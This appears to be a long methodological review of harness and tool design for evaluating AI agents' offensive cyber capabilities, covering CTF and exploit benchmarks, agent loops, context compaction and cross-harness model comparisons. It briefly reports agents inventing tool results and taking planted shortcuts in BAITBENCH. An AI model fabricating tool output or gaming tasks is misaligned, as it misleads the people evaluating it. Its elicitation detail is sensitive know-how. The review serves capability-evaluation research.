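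Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is easier than showing that it hasn't. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. The published results come from a configuration with Daybreak Blue access, OpenAI's programme for defenders, rather than from the default product. That is appropriate for measuring the most the model can do, but the results don't show what an ordinary user could get from it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework was under revision.

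The Frontier Model Forum's report describes a looser consensus. Developers often test a model before applying safeguards, to measure its maximum capability, and again with safeguards in place. They test once more close to release to catch gains from late training. The Forum also recommends basing threshold decisions on several kinds of evidence, though it says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. It sets no minimum budget or harness standard, so two companies could both follow its advice and elicit very different levels of capability from the same model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own elicitation requirements.

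### Whether maximal elicitation describes anyone

Someone could object that no real attacker resembles a maximal test. Few criminals have a model with its refusals removed, a harness built by specialists, tens of millions of tokens per attempt and a practice network that nobody defends. A score from such a test may exaggerate the danger and lead a company to withhold a model that defenders could use. OpenAI warns that too large a budget in tests of safeguards can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

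A maximal score is a bad forecast of how much harm a typical criminal will do next month, and a test built around a described attacker gives a better one. But a threshold decision has to hold for the most capable attackers in the company's threat model, and for as long as the model remains available. Elicitation also gets easier over time. In 2024 it took a specialist team at Google to build Naptime, but the coding agent in RAND's later test was an ordinary product. Many attackers may therefore have a setup a year after release that none had on release day.

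The two kinds of test also work well in sequence. If a model fails under the strongest elicitation a tester can manage, weaker attackers with the same access are unlikely to succeed, so there is little need to run a separate test for each. If it succeeds, the tester can remove the advantages one at a time, starting with the expert-built harness or the large budget, to see which kinds of attacker could still succeed.

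## Choosing security tools for the agent

Testers have to decide which programs the agent may run and how the harness lets the model operate them, whether the goal is to find the most the model can do or to imitate a particular attacker. A poor interface can ruin a run even when all the right software is present.

| Tool | What it gives the agent | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | Runs one command and returns the text that it printed | Programs that wait for more input |
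| Interactive terminal | Keeps a program open between turns, so the agent can answer its questions | Uses up a turn for each exchange |
| Debugger | Runs a program step by step and shows what is in its memory | Faults that depend on timing |
| Disassembler or decompiler | Turns a compiled program into processor instructions (disassembler) or approximate source code (decompiler) | Very long output, and little benefit if the task includes the source code |
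| Scripting environment | Does exact calculations, processes files and exchanges data with servers, usually in Python | Missing libraries |
| Security system image | Supplies a ready-made system, such as Kali Linux, with common security programs installed | Graphical programs, which a text-only harness can't operate |

These tools overlap. A Python script can do much of what an interactive terminal does, and an agent with "only a shell" on Kali Linux can start any of the text-based security programs that come with Kali.

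### Programs that wait for an answer

A simple harness runs each command to the end and returns whatever it printed. This works for listing files, but it fails with a program that waits for input, such as a login prompt, a debugger or a puzzle server that sends an arithmetic problem. The program can't finish without input, and the model can't respond because the harness hasn't yet returned the program's output. Eventually the harness stops the command, and the model gets a time-out or an empty result.

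*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with netcat, a basic program for exchanging text with a server. The plain command line returned netcat's results only after the input had ended, so the agent couldn't send a line, read the reply and adjust. An agent can sometimes supply all its answers in advance, but not if a later answer depends on the reply to an earlier one.

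An interactive session solves the problem by keeping the program running between turns. Ji and colleagues gave their agent three functions: one opens a connection, one sends a line and immediately returns the reply, and one closes the connection. But a ten-line conversation then takes ten turns. Their agent had 30 turns per puzzle and hit that limit in 82% of its failures on InterCode-CTF, which they thought might be partly due to the interactive sessions. Testers who add an interactive terminal should also raise the turn limit, or the new tool may look worse than it is.

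*Cybench* compared a plain shell with a terminal that stayed open and accepted individual keystrokes. Each model had three attempts at each of 40 puzzles and needed only one success. With the open terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight puzzles instead of seven. With the puzzles broken into guided steps, its count rose from seven to eleven. In one run, Claude noticed that a network scan was taking too long, interrupted it and started a narrower one, which it could not have done in the plain shell.

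GPT-4o did worse with the same terminal, solving four puzzles instead of seven without guidance and eight instead of nine with it. The terminal ran a command only if the model ended it with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter, and GPT-4o often left this out. In one attempt, the harness kept reporting no output for 30 seconds, and the model concluded that the terminal was faulty. The model took eight more of its 15 allowed turns to add the newline, then left it out again. A harness that added the newline itself might have prevented much of the loss. Differences of one to three puzzles could also be partly luck.

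### What happens when testers take tools away

EnIGMA, the agent that solved 72 InterCode-CTF puzzles in 2024, keeps sessions open with GDB, a standard debugger, and pwntools, a Python library for exchanging data with programs and servers. It also summarises long output before the model reads it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), a review of AI agents that carry out test attacks, reports the results of removing parts of EnIGMA. The interactive tools added 2.1%, and demonstrations (worked examples in the prompt) added 6.2%. The full agent solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench, more than three times the previous best.

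If these figures are right, worked examples helped about three times as much as the interactive tools. But the survey doesn't make clear which benchmark the gains come from or whether they are percentage points. On the 200 puzzles of NYU CTF Bench, 2.1 points would be about four puzzles. The survey is also unreliable in places. For example, it gives Ji and colleagues' 73 solved puzzles out of 100 as 36.5%.

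Ji and colleagues removed several tools at once: the interactive sessions, short hints on using particular commands, and IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler they had chosen because its output was easier to read than that of Ghidra, the free alternative. Without them, GPT-4 Turbo solved 61 InterCode-CTF puzzles instead of 73, and 8 of the 200 NYU puzzles instead of 18. These tests can't show which tool mattered most.

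The bundle seems to have helped the agent understand the puzzles at least as much as exploit them, perhaps because the decompiled code was easier to read, although the paper concludes that it mainly helped the agent exploit flaws it had already understood. In the paper's own counts, the agent identified the flaw in 82 InterCode-CTF puzzles with the bundle and 69 without it, a drop of 13, while the number of solved puzzles dropped by 12.

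Later research suggests that a debugger can matter very little. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested how well agents could reproduce patched flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Removing the debugger, GDB, left the success rate unchanged in the Medium setting and lowered it by one percentage point in the XHigh setting. The agents had mostly used GDB to confirm that their input reached the flawed code or changed a value there. That rarely helps with race conditions, which are flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations. Without GDB, the agents didn't find a comparable way to see inside the kernel, so they apparently managed without the information. Naptime's debugger came with three other tools, so its share of that harness's gains is unknown.

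Being able to run code and see the result matters far more than having specialist programs. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) presents a system of cooperating agents whose success rate on Cybench fell from 59.1% to 17.5% without feedback from running code. Testers should make sure this feedback works before they spend time on specialist programs.

### How tools can lower a score

Security tools can return more text than some models can take in at once. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this with decompiled programs when they adapted EnIGMA for *Cyber-Zero*, and they replaced its language-model summariser with a simpler one. Context compaction may not help, because a single result can be larger than the model's entire context limit. Exceeding that limit caused about 15% of the failures of Ji and colleagues' agent on NYU CTF Bench. In a transcript, the full record of a run, the sign is a very long result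 followed by an error about length, or by the agent looking for something it has already found. A harness can avoid this by saving long output to a file and returning only the beginning, so that the agent can search the rest.

When Ji and colleagues read the logs of earlier InterCode-CTF runs, they found many failures in which the agent's script needed a Python library that wasn't installed, such as cryptography or gmpy2, which handles very large numbers. The agents then failed to fix the errors that came up during installation, so the transcript shows an import error followed by many turns of installation commands. Those commands usually can't succeed if the test machine has no internet access.

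**A model may misuse its interface.** GPT-4o's missing newlines are one example, and an unfamiliar format for tool calls could cause similar trouble. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gave its models Bash (a common shell), Python and a way to submit answers. Its prompt required a custom format for using them and forbade the models' built-in method of calling tools. The stated aim was a level playing field that still preserved maximum capability, but these goals can conflict because a model trained on its own format may make more mistakes in a new one. Rejected or malformed calls are the usual sign. The survey also describes "soliloquizing", in which an agent invents tool results without calling the tool. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the model's text with the harness's log of calls, but not from a pass-or-fail score.

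**Too many tools at once.** Each extra tool adds instructions to the prompt and another choice at every turn, so a long list could plausibly distract a model. There is little direct evidence for this. *Cybench* suggests that the added complexity of the open terminal and of web search could explain why GPT-4o did worse with them, but it added only one at a time. The survey describes another agent, STRIATUM-CTF, whose results on just 15 puzzles did not differ significantly between a 4,147-line context and a 55-line one. An overloaded agent would probably switch between several programs for the same job without finishing with any. Ji and colleagues kept instructions short by showing a hint only when the agent used the relevant tool. For instance, an agent that asked for processor instructions got a suggestion to look at the decompiled code.

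### Whether newer models need more than a shell

Happe and Cito expect tasks to require less scaffolding as models improve, and their results fit that view. Their small harness, Cochise, gives the model only shell commands on a Kali Linux machine. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each took over all three Windows domains (groups of centrally managed computers) on the practice network in three of five runs. But Kali supplied the security programs, and Happe and Cito didn't report runs on a system without them. They also say that the network resembles that of a badly maintained small company and leaves little room to measure further progress.

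The tools that agents choose for themselves support the same conclusion. *Capture the Flags* (2026) rewrote puzzle code to make it more complex without changing what it does. Agents used tools nearly twice as often on the rewritten puzzles, but most of the extra calls were to Python and to basic utilities for searching and displaying text. Milner and colleagues found that the exploitation stage of a run consisted mostly of writing and running a script, except in web puzzles. Specialist tools might still have helped in both studies, since an agent may ignore a useful program that it doesn't know how to use.

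Anthropic's exploit tests show how much the model itself can matter. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarks, including *ExploitBench* (2026), which uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and automatic checks look for 16 separate capabilities, the highest being the ability to run any code in the V8 process. All models ran in the same harness with 300 turns and three trials. In a second version of the test, the harness also told a model to keep going if it stopped early and to wrap up when it was running out of turns.

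Across both versions, Claude Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any. Only one other system on the leaderboard reached that level, on two flaws, and it used a proprietary harness.

*ExploitGym* (2026) instead runs each model in its developer's recommended harness, with a two-hour limit and security defences switched off. For each of 898 patched flaws, the agent gets the source code, build scripts, a compiled copy, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. In Claude Code, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. GPT-5.5 solved 120 in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Claude Code and Codex CLI are general coding agents rather than security products. Enabling the standard defences lowered success rates substantially.

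Anthropic's third test, SCONE-bench, uses 12 real attacks on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold money. The agent has to find the flaw and steal the funds in a local simulation, and the score is the total value stolen in the best of eight attempts. Mythos Preview scored about $35 million.

The tenfold gap between two Claude models in the same harness is much larger than any loss from removing a single tool in the experiments above. But Cheng and colleagues didn't report runs with tools added or removed, so their results can't show that Mythos Preview had every tool that would have helped it. *ExploitGym* also supplies the source code, which removes most of the need for a decompiler.

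There is also evidence against the shell-only view. *ExploitBench*'s two successes with a proprietary harness suggest that the shared harness may have held at least one model back. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), which tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 40 *ExploitGym* cases, removing any major part of the harness reduced the number solved. Those parts were planning stages, guidance, parallel work and memory, so the result concerns the agent loop rather than security tools. Web tasks are a clearer exception. Ji and colleagues say that their agent did worse on these than comparable human players partly because it couldn't use graphical programs such as Burp Suite.

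A shell, Python and an image with many tools installed are therefore probably close to enough for a strong model that has the source code. The evidence is much weaker for web tasks, programs available only as binaries, and smaller models. Happe and Cito say smaller models benefit more from a structured harness.

### A procedure for choosing and checking a tool set

Leaving a tool out is sometimes the right choice. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a harness with a shell and three file tools, but no compiler or Python. The researchers wanted to compare how well agents used their submissions to a test server, and an agent that could build and test the program locally would have needed fewer submissions. Leaving out the compiler and Python suits that comparison, but it would be a poor way to find a model's best performance.

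1. Write down the purpose of the test and what the target requires, such as a live conversation with a server or the reading of compiled code.
2. Start with a shell, an interactive session, Python with the common security libraries and a standard security image. Remove only what the assumed attacker would lack.
3. Before any model runs, carry out a known solution through the harness itself. This reveals missing packages, blocked connections and commands that hang.
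4. Run each model on a few practice tasks and read the transcripts for time-outs, import errors, cut-off output and malformed calls. Fix these faults before comparing scores.
5. Add specialist tools one at a time, with a higher turn limit where a tool needs it, and repeat each task several times. One puzzle in a set of 40 is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a single pass can't reliably detect the 2.1% gain reported for EnIGMA's interactive tools.
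6. Fix the tool set before the scored runs, and publish the image, the program versions and the instructions that the model received.

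## Designing the agent loop

The tester also has to design the agent loop, the cycle of action and result that the harness runs. The loop determines what the model sees at each turn, how it recovers from mistakes and when the run ends. On one set of 40 practice networks, changing the loop raised the same model's successes from 3 networks to 37, but on CTF puzzles an elaborate loop has sometimes added almost nothing.

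### The parts of a loop

The loop begins with the system prompt, the instructions that normally stay at the top of the record for the whole run. Most testers write one template and fill in the details of each task. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness for CTF puzzles in which an "auto-prompter" agent explores the puzzle for up to five rounds and then writes the prompt. Such a prompt can be more specific than a template, but an early mistake affects everything after it. On one puzzle, the auto-prompter followed a misleading clue, and its prompt made the other agents focus on the wrong variables.

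Some loops have a planning step, in which the model writes a plan and revises it as results arrive. In simpler loops, the model only writes its reasoning before each action.

Next the model chooses an action, usually one shell command or one tool call. A harness can also offer larger actions. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness for attacks on networks of many machines. The model writes short Python functions, and one function can scan every network the agent knows about, which would take an agent with a plain shell many turns.

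Some actions fail, for example because the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. The harness can return an error message and let the model try again, or it can end the run. Udeshi and colleagues saw Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash call invented functions named "decode" and "strip", and the run then failed with an error. The model made the mistake, but a harness that let it try again might have limited the loss to one turn.

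The record grows with every turn, so the harness also needs a way to manage memory. D-CIPHER cuts each result to 25,000 characters. Its executor agents, which carry out single jobs, see only their last five actions and results, plus their own written reasoning. Incalmo keeps facts about the network in a database that the model can query.

A stopping rule ends the run. D-CIPHER stops when its planner submits the correct flag or gives up, after 30 planner rounds, or after $3 of model costs. Letting the model give up saves money, but it may then abandon a puzzle it could have solved. Without that option, a stuck agent may repeat itself until it reaches a limit. McFadyen and colleagues therefore use a repetition guard. A separate language model compares the submitted answers, and the harness ends the run after three or more equivalent ones in a row.

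The last part is submission. McFadyen and colleagues allow up to 999 submissions per run, so a failing run normally runs out of tokens or triggers the repetition guard before reaching that limit. In D-CIPHER only the planner can submit, so a flag could be lost if an executor found it but didn't pass it on. Udeshi and colleagues therefore count a puzzle as solved if the correct flag appears anywhere in the agents' conversation. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it would be too generous for testing what an unattended agent delivers.

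### Context compaction

McFadyen and colleagues used the default summary method of Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. It works like this:

1. The harness adds each action and result to the record, and the model reads the record at the next turn.
2. The harness counts the tokens in the record and changes nothing up to 130,000.
3. Once the record passes 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary of the earlier turns.
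4. The harness replaces those turns with the summary, and the run continues.
5. The record grows again, and the harness repeats the process whenever it passes the threshold.

The threshold is about 65% of 200,000 tokens, the smallest context limit among the models tested, so it leaves room for a long result or long reasoning. The study's cyber data came from earlier AISI tests with a "near-identical" protocol, so some settings may have differed.

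A small token budget can run out before the harness compacts the record, because the model rereads the record on every turn. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the harness compacts the record at 130,000. The record reaches that length after 65 turns, by which time the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 65), or about 4.3 million tokens. A run with a budget of 2.5 million would end after about 49 turns, before any compaction. With the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed on its CTF tasks, the harness would compact the record about eleven times.

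The model can no longer see whatever the summary leaves out. If the summary omits failed attempts, the agent may repeat them. A summary can also get one character of a password or file path wrong, which makes it useless, or present a guess about a server as fact. These losses add up over a long run. If each summary preserved a given detail with a probability of 95%, the detail would survive eleven summaries only 57% of the time.

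It is unclear how much losing details in compaction hurts agents' performance in practice. McFadyen and colleagues combined compaction with larger budgets and repeated submissions, and their main results don't separate the effects. Testers can limit the loss by having the agent write exact values and failed attempts to a notes file that compaction doesn't change. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents ARTEMIS, a harness that combines notes, a task list and summaries. It splits a long run into sessions, and between sessions it summarises progress and clears the record.

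### A planner with specialists

Another way to keep the record short is to divide the work between several agents. In D-CIPHER, a planner explores the puzzle briefly and then delegates one job at a time, each to a new executor that starts with an empty record and has up to 100 rounds. The planner sees only the summary that the executor returns, so thousands of lines of decompiled code never enter its record.

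These handovers can lose information in the same way as compaction. On one cryptography puzzle, each new executor had to re-examine the files the previous one had worked on, which eventually led to errors. EnIGMA, with a single main agent, solved the same puzzle by refining one script over several attempts.

Udeshi and colleagues ran D-CIPHER on the 200 puzzles of NYU CTF Bench and then removed one agent at a time. They also re-ran the benchmark's original single-agent harness with the same models. EnIGMA's scores come from its own paper, which may have used older versions of the models.

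| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original single-agent harness | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| EnIGMA | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| D-CIPHER without the planner | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| D-CIPHER without the auto-prompter | 22.0% | 9.5% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of the gain seems to come from splitting the work between planner and executors, since the score without the planner was only one point above the original harness's. But the planner can't make up for weak executors. The score fell from 19.0% to 13.0% when the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku did the executors' work.

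GPT-4o's results are much weaker evidence about the design. Removing an agent reduced the number of puzzles it solved by two or three, but so did lowering the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) from 1.0 to 0.95. Udeshi and colleagues took the drop at the lower temperature as a sign that creativity helps. The change in temperature was so small that luck seems a likelier explanation, and if so, luck could also explain the differences between the versions of D-CIPHER.

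On Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 22.5% of the tasks in D-CIPHER and 15.0% in the original harness. On 50 puzzles from the training site HackTheBox, it solved 44% and 38% respectively. The paper's headline figure of 22.0% on NYU CTF Bench comes from the version without the auto-prompter, while its Cybench figure comes from the version with it. Udeshi and colleagues sensibly developed the design on 55 separate puzzles, but choosing the better version for each benchmark afterwards makes the harness look somewhat better than it is.

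### A command layer between model and network

Incalmo changes the division of labour more radically. The model chooses among five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching for information and copying data out. Ordinary programs, not language models, turn each task into commands. The model plans with the help of a database of known machines and services, and a service that suggests possible routes to a target. Another service keeps control of the machines that the agent has taken over.

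Singer and colleagues tested this design on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Each system had five attempts per network and 75 minutes per attempt, and a network counted as a success if any attempt reached at least one important machine or data set. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks, while the same model with an expert-written prompt and a plain shell succeeded on 3. The success criterion is lenient, but Incalmo also succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, and the plain shell did so on none.

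Part of the reason is visible in the plain shell's logs. In the networks that Singer and colleagues examined, 47% to 90% of the agents' tasks were irrelevant to the goal, and the agents carried out 6% to 41% of tasks incorrectly. One run's record reached 54,000 tokens over 108 commands, including one result with more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

Incalmo was tested on ten of the networks with parts removed, to find out which parts mattered. Without its five high-level tasks, it failed on all ten networks with each of ten models, although the models still had 19 predefined smaller actions. Without access to the database and route service, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In another test, on three networks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the work of all the task programs itself and succeeded on none, though it might have done better with a limit higher than ten interactions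 per task.

Incalmo's score of 37 therefore measures a model's planning combined with a library of security software that carries out the plan. The score is relevant to an attacker who has such a library, but it is little evidence of whether the model could carry out the attack itself. The networks contained only known flaws and had no defenders. Singer and colleagues built both the harness and the benchmark, which may have made the harness fit the benchmark unusually well.

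When Lin and colleagues tested Incalmo on a real network, it stalled during early exploration and found nothing, which they attribute to its rigid task structure. They used GPT-5, which Singer and colleagues couldn't test because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks, so the safeguards may also have contributed to the failure.

### One model in three harnesses

That real network belonged to a university and had about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS was the most elaborate harness in the test. Its supervisor can start any number of sub-agents, a separate module writes each one's instructions, and a checking module reviews every finding before submission. Lin and colleagues scored valid findings by difficulty and severity. With GPT-5 in all three harnesses, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, OpenAI's Codex 38.6, and CyAgent, the simple harness from the Cybench project, 19.4.

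The gap in valid findings is smaller, with about six for ARTEMIS and four for each of the others. Some of the gap may come from persistence rather than division of labour. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the researchers scored the first ten. They didn't report results for a version of Codex that restarted whenever it stopped, which would have helped separate the two effects.

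Each configuration apparently had a single run, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small for statistical tests. The choice of models mattered at least as much as the harness. ARTEMIS with a mixture of other models scored 95.2. Even with its checking module, only 55% of the findings that ARTEMIS submitted with GPT-5 were valid.

ARTEMIS's advantage almost disappeared on Cybench. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the puzzles with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference of about one puzzle, which Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. They hadn't expected a large gain, because ARTEMIS improves planning over a long operation and doesn't add security knowledge.

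### The case for a simple loop

Happe and Cito observe that simpler harnesses with more capable models have gradually replaced the complex early ones in research on automated penetration testing. If models learn to plan and track long tasks themselves, a specialised loop is a temporary aid. Their harness, Cochise, has 630 lines of code, compared with 4,902 in the core of Incalmo and 9,100 in the core of CAI, another open-source security agent.

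Cochise's success with two recent models is good evidence that a small harness can be enough, but it doesn't show that a small harness does as well as a large one, because Happe and Cito ran no larger harness on the same network. Cochise is also less minimal than its size suggests, since it has a planner and disposable executors. Discarding each executor keeps its confusion from spreading to the next, but doesn't undo anything it did to the target. This design may matter, since mini-SWE-agent, which has no long-term memory management, stalled on the same network.

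The Cybench comparison is stronger evidence for simplicity, because it kept the model fixed. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% in the simple CyAgent harness, so changing the model made a larger difference than changing the harness did. AISI also uses a simple loop, with one agent, a shell, Python and compaction. Claude Mythos Preview got its results on The Last Ones in a nearly identical setup.

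The Incalmo results suggest the opposite, but none of the models that Singer and colleagues tested is newer than Claude Sonnet 4. A current model with a plain shell might close much of the gap. But in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, the newer GLM-5.3 still benefited from every major part of its harness.

A single loop with compaction is a reasonable starting point for puzzles and strong models. Using several agents makes more sense when the task involves many machines and long runs, or when the model is small. A tester who wants to measure a model's best performance should try both designs on practice tasks, then choose one before the scored runs.

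### Signs that the loop caused the failure

The clearest way to test whether the loop caused a failure is to change only the loop and rerun the same model. Testers can't do this for every failure, so they need to know which transcripts are suspicious.

When an agent repeats itself, the harness may be at fault if the agent can no longer see its earlier attempt, for example because a summary left it out. If the attempt is still available, the model is the likelier cause. In one Incalmo run, Claude 3.5 Haiku took over the same 15 web servers twice and lost 35 minutes, although it could have looked up its earlier work in the database. Repeated answers may also mean that the model has run out of ideas. On three of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks outside security, at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

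An agent that gives up early ends its run with most of its budget unused. CAI, running Claude Sonnet 4, once found some web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and gave up without looking for flaws in the servers. If the agent makes progress when the tester resumes the run with an instruction to continue, the stopping rule was at fault. The tendency to quit also depends on the model. In D-CIPHER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually worked until it reached the cost limit, while the other models usually gave up.

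Lost state is easiest to see just after a compaction or a handover between agents. The agent reopens a file, asks for a password it already had, or repeats a job another agent has finished. Restoring the missing detail and continuing from that point shows whether losing it caused the failure.

When a model writes a malformed tool call, it describes an action but nothing happens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B often used the wrong syntax for its calls, and D-CIPHER treated them as ordinary text. The model's score of 3.0% on NYU CTF Bench may therefore partly reflect the call format. Udeshi and colleagues concluded that the model cannot operate as an agent, but that is too strong, because they tested only one call format and suggested that the model might need a simpler one.

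## Comparing models on a shared harness

Ranking models in a shared harness can be unfair even though each model gets the same prompts, tools and limits, because a harness can suit one model and hamper another. Cybench's open terminal, for example, helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o, so a tester who used only that terminal would have underrated GPT-4o.

### Three ways to pair models with harnesses

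| Design | What the result supports | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One shared harness | Model A beats model B in this harness | Hides the skill of a model that fits the harness badly |
| Each developer's own harness | Product A beats product B | Doesn't separate the model from the harness |
| Best of several harnesses for each model | Model A's best observed score beats model B's | Multiplies the number of runs, and luck inflates the best score |

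A shared harness is the design that takes the fewest resources. According to Happe and Cito, a good research harness can run models from several vendors under one interface.

A developer's own harness is closer to what customers and many attackers use, and ExploitGym tests models in their developers' harnesses. But the model and the harness then change together. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also uses each developer's own harness for its main results. It reports reruns of two models in OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with many models. GPT-5.4's shortcut rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the gap between the models shrank from 20 points to 9, so the harnesses may have produced part of the original gap.

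Testing each model in the best of several harnesses comes closest to measuring what it can do, but this may gain little over a good shared harness. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, software and similar tasks, once each. They chose a harness for each model on some of the tasks and checked the choice on the rest. Choosing by model raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points compared with using one harness for all models, and left average scores almost unchanged. However, the harness made a large difference in some cases. The small model Qwen3.8-27B scored from 25.9 to 65.1 out of 100, depending on its harness.

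### A ranking that reverses

The largest of the recent comparisons to show a reversal at the top of the field is Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*. They tested 66 configurations on three benchmarks of general computer work, none of them about security. Five models each ran in four harnesses that accept any model, and Claude and GPT also ran in their developers' own harnesses. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, two of the models solved these numbers of tasks in two of the harnesses:

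| | OpenHands | PI | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Harness's average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

Claude leads by 5 tasks in OpenHands and trails by 19 in PI. The interaction is the part of a score that neither the model's average nor the harness's average explains:

interaction = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

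The interaction for Claude in OpenHands is 36 − 27.5 − 33.5 + 31 = 6, because Claude solved 36 tasks there and the averages for Claude and OpenHands together predict 30. The interaction is also +6 for GPT-6 Astra in PI, and it is −6 for the other two pairings. GPT-6 Astra leads by 7 tasks on average, but the interaction adds 12 tasks to that lead in PI and subtracts 12 in OpenHands. In a two-by-two table, the ranking reverses whenever twice the size of the interaction is larger than the average gap between the models.

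A harness can also change scores greatly without changing the gap between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on software-repair tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% in one harness to 34% in another, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. The weaker harness would be enough to rank those two models, but it would badly understate what either can do.

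Li and colleagues read the run records to find out why some models fit some harnesses better than others. PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can use up the rest of the run. GPT-6 Astra, which did well in PI, set its own time limit on more than half of its shell calls there. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made the same mistake with an image-editing program in two harnesses. In openJiuwen, the shell returned a time-out after five minutes, and the model found the fault and finished the task. In PI, the command hung until the 40-minute limit and the run scored zero. OpenHands has a different weakness. It ends a run after repeated identical failures, and this rule stopped 55 runs, 48 of them Kimi K3's.

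Models did not always score highest with their developer's own harness. Claude Code gave Claude its top score on two of the three benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its top score. The best harness varied by benchmark for four of the five models.

Li and colleagues counted one run per task and left most settings at each harness's defaults, so they can't say which component caused Claude's drop in PI. They also had to assemble the openJiuwen agent themselves from a framework, so its good results are weaker evidence about ready-made harnesses.

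### Who is to blame for a failure

Repeated runs make a reversal more convincing. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models in each of four harnesses on general agent benchmarks, running every task four times. On 45 software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI, 36% to 31%, but lost in OpenCode, 32% to 63%. The same calculation as before gives an interaction of about 9 points.

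The reversal depends on how the tester scores the four runs. It appears in the figures above, which are averages, but if a task counts as solved when any of the four runs solves it, MiniMax leads in Codex CLI too, by 56% to 47%. A tester concerned with attackers who get several tries would therefore see no reversal between these harnesses.

To find out whether the model or the harness was at fault, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a run ended normally with output that the marking software could evaluate, correct or not. They then computed interactions for this rate. Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below expectation on software repair and 14.4 points above it on long planning tasks. Its average interaction over six benchmarks was 0.1, which hides these two large effects in opposite directions.

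A low score may be due to the harness even when every run ends normally. On a benchmark of multi-day office work, Kimi K2.7 ended every Codex CLI run normally and scored 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it ended only 88% of runs normally but scored 70.

Zhang and colleagues' results offer some support for using one shared harness. OpenCode had the best overall fit across models and stayed first when the researchers left out any single model or benchmark, but the order of the harnesses below it changed.

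### Changing the harness or just running it again

Some apparent harness effects are due to chance. To test for this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, mostly on software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They compared how many tasks switched between pass and fail when they changed the harness with how many switched when they reran the tasks with nothing changed.

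On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model and harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. No harness led consistently across the seven models. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models, although Claude Code sends the model about 20 times as much fixed text at every step.

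A single run can give a misleading comparison between harnesses. On the first run through the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second run, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

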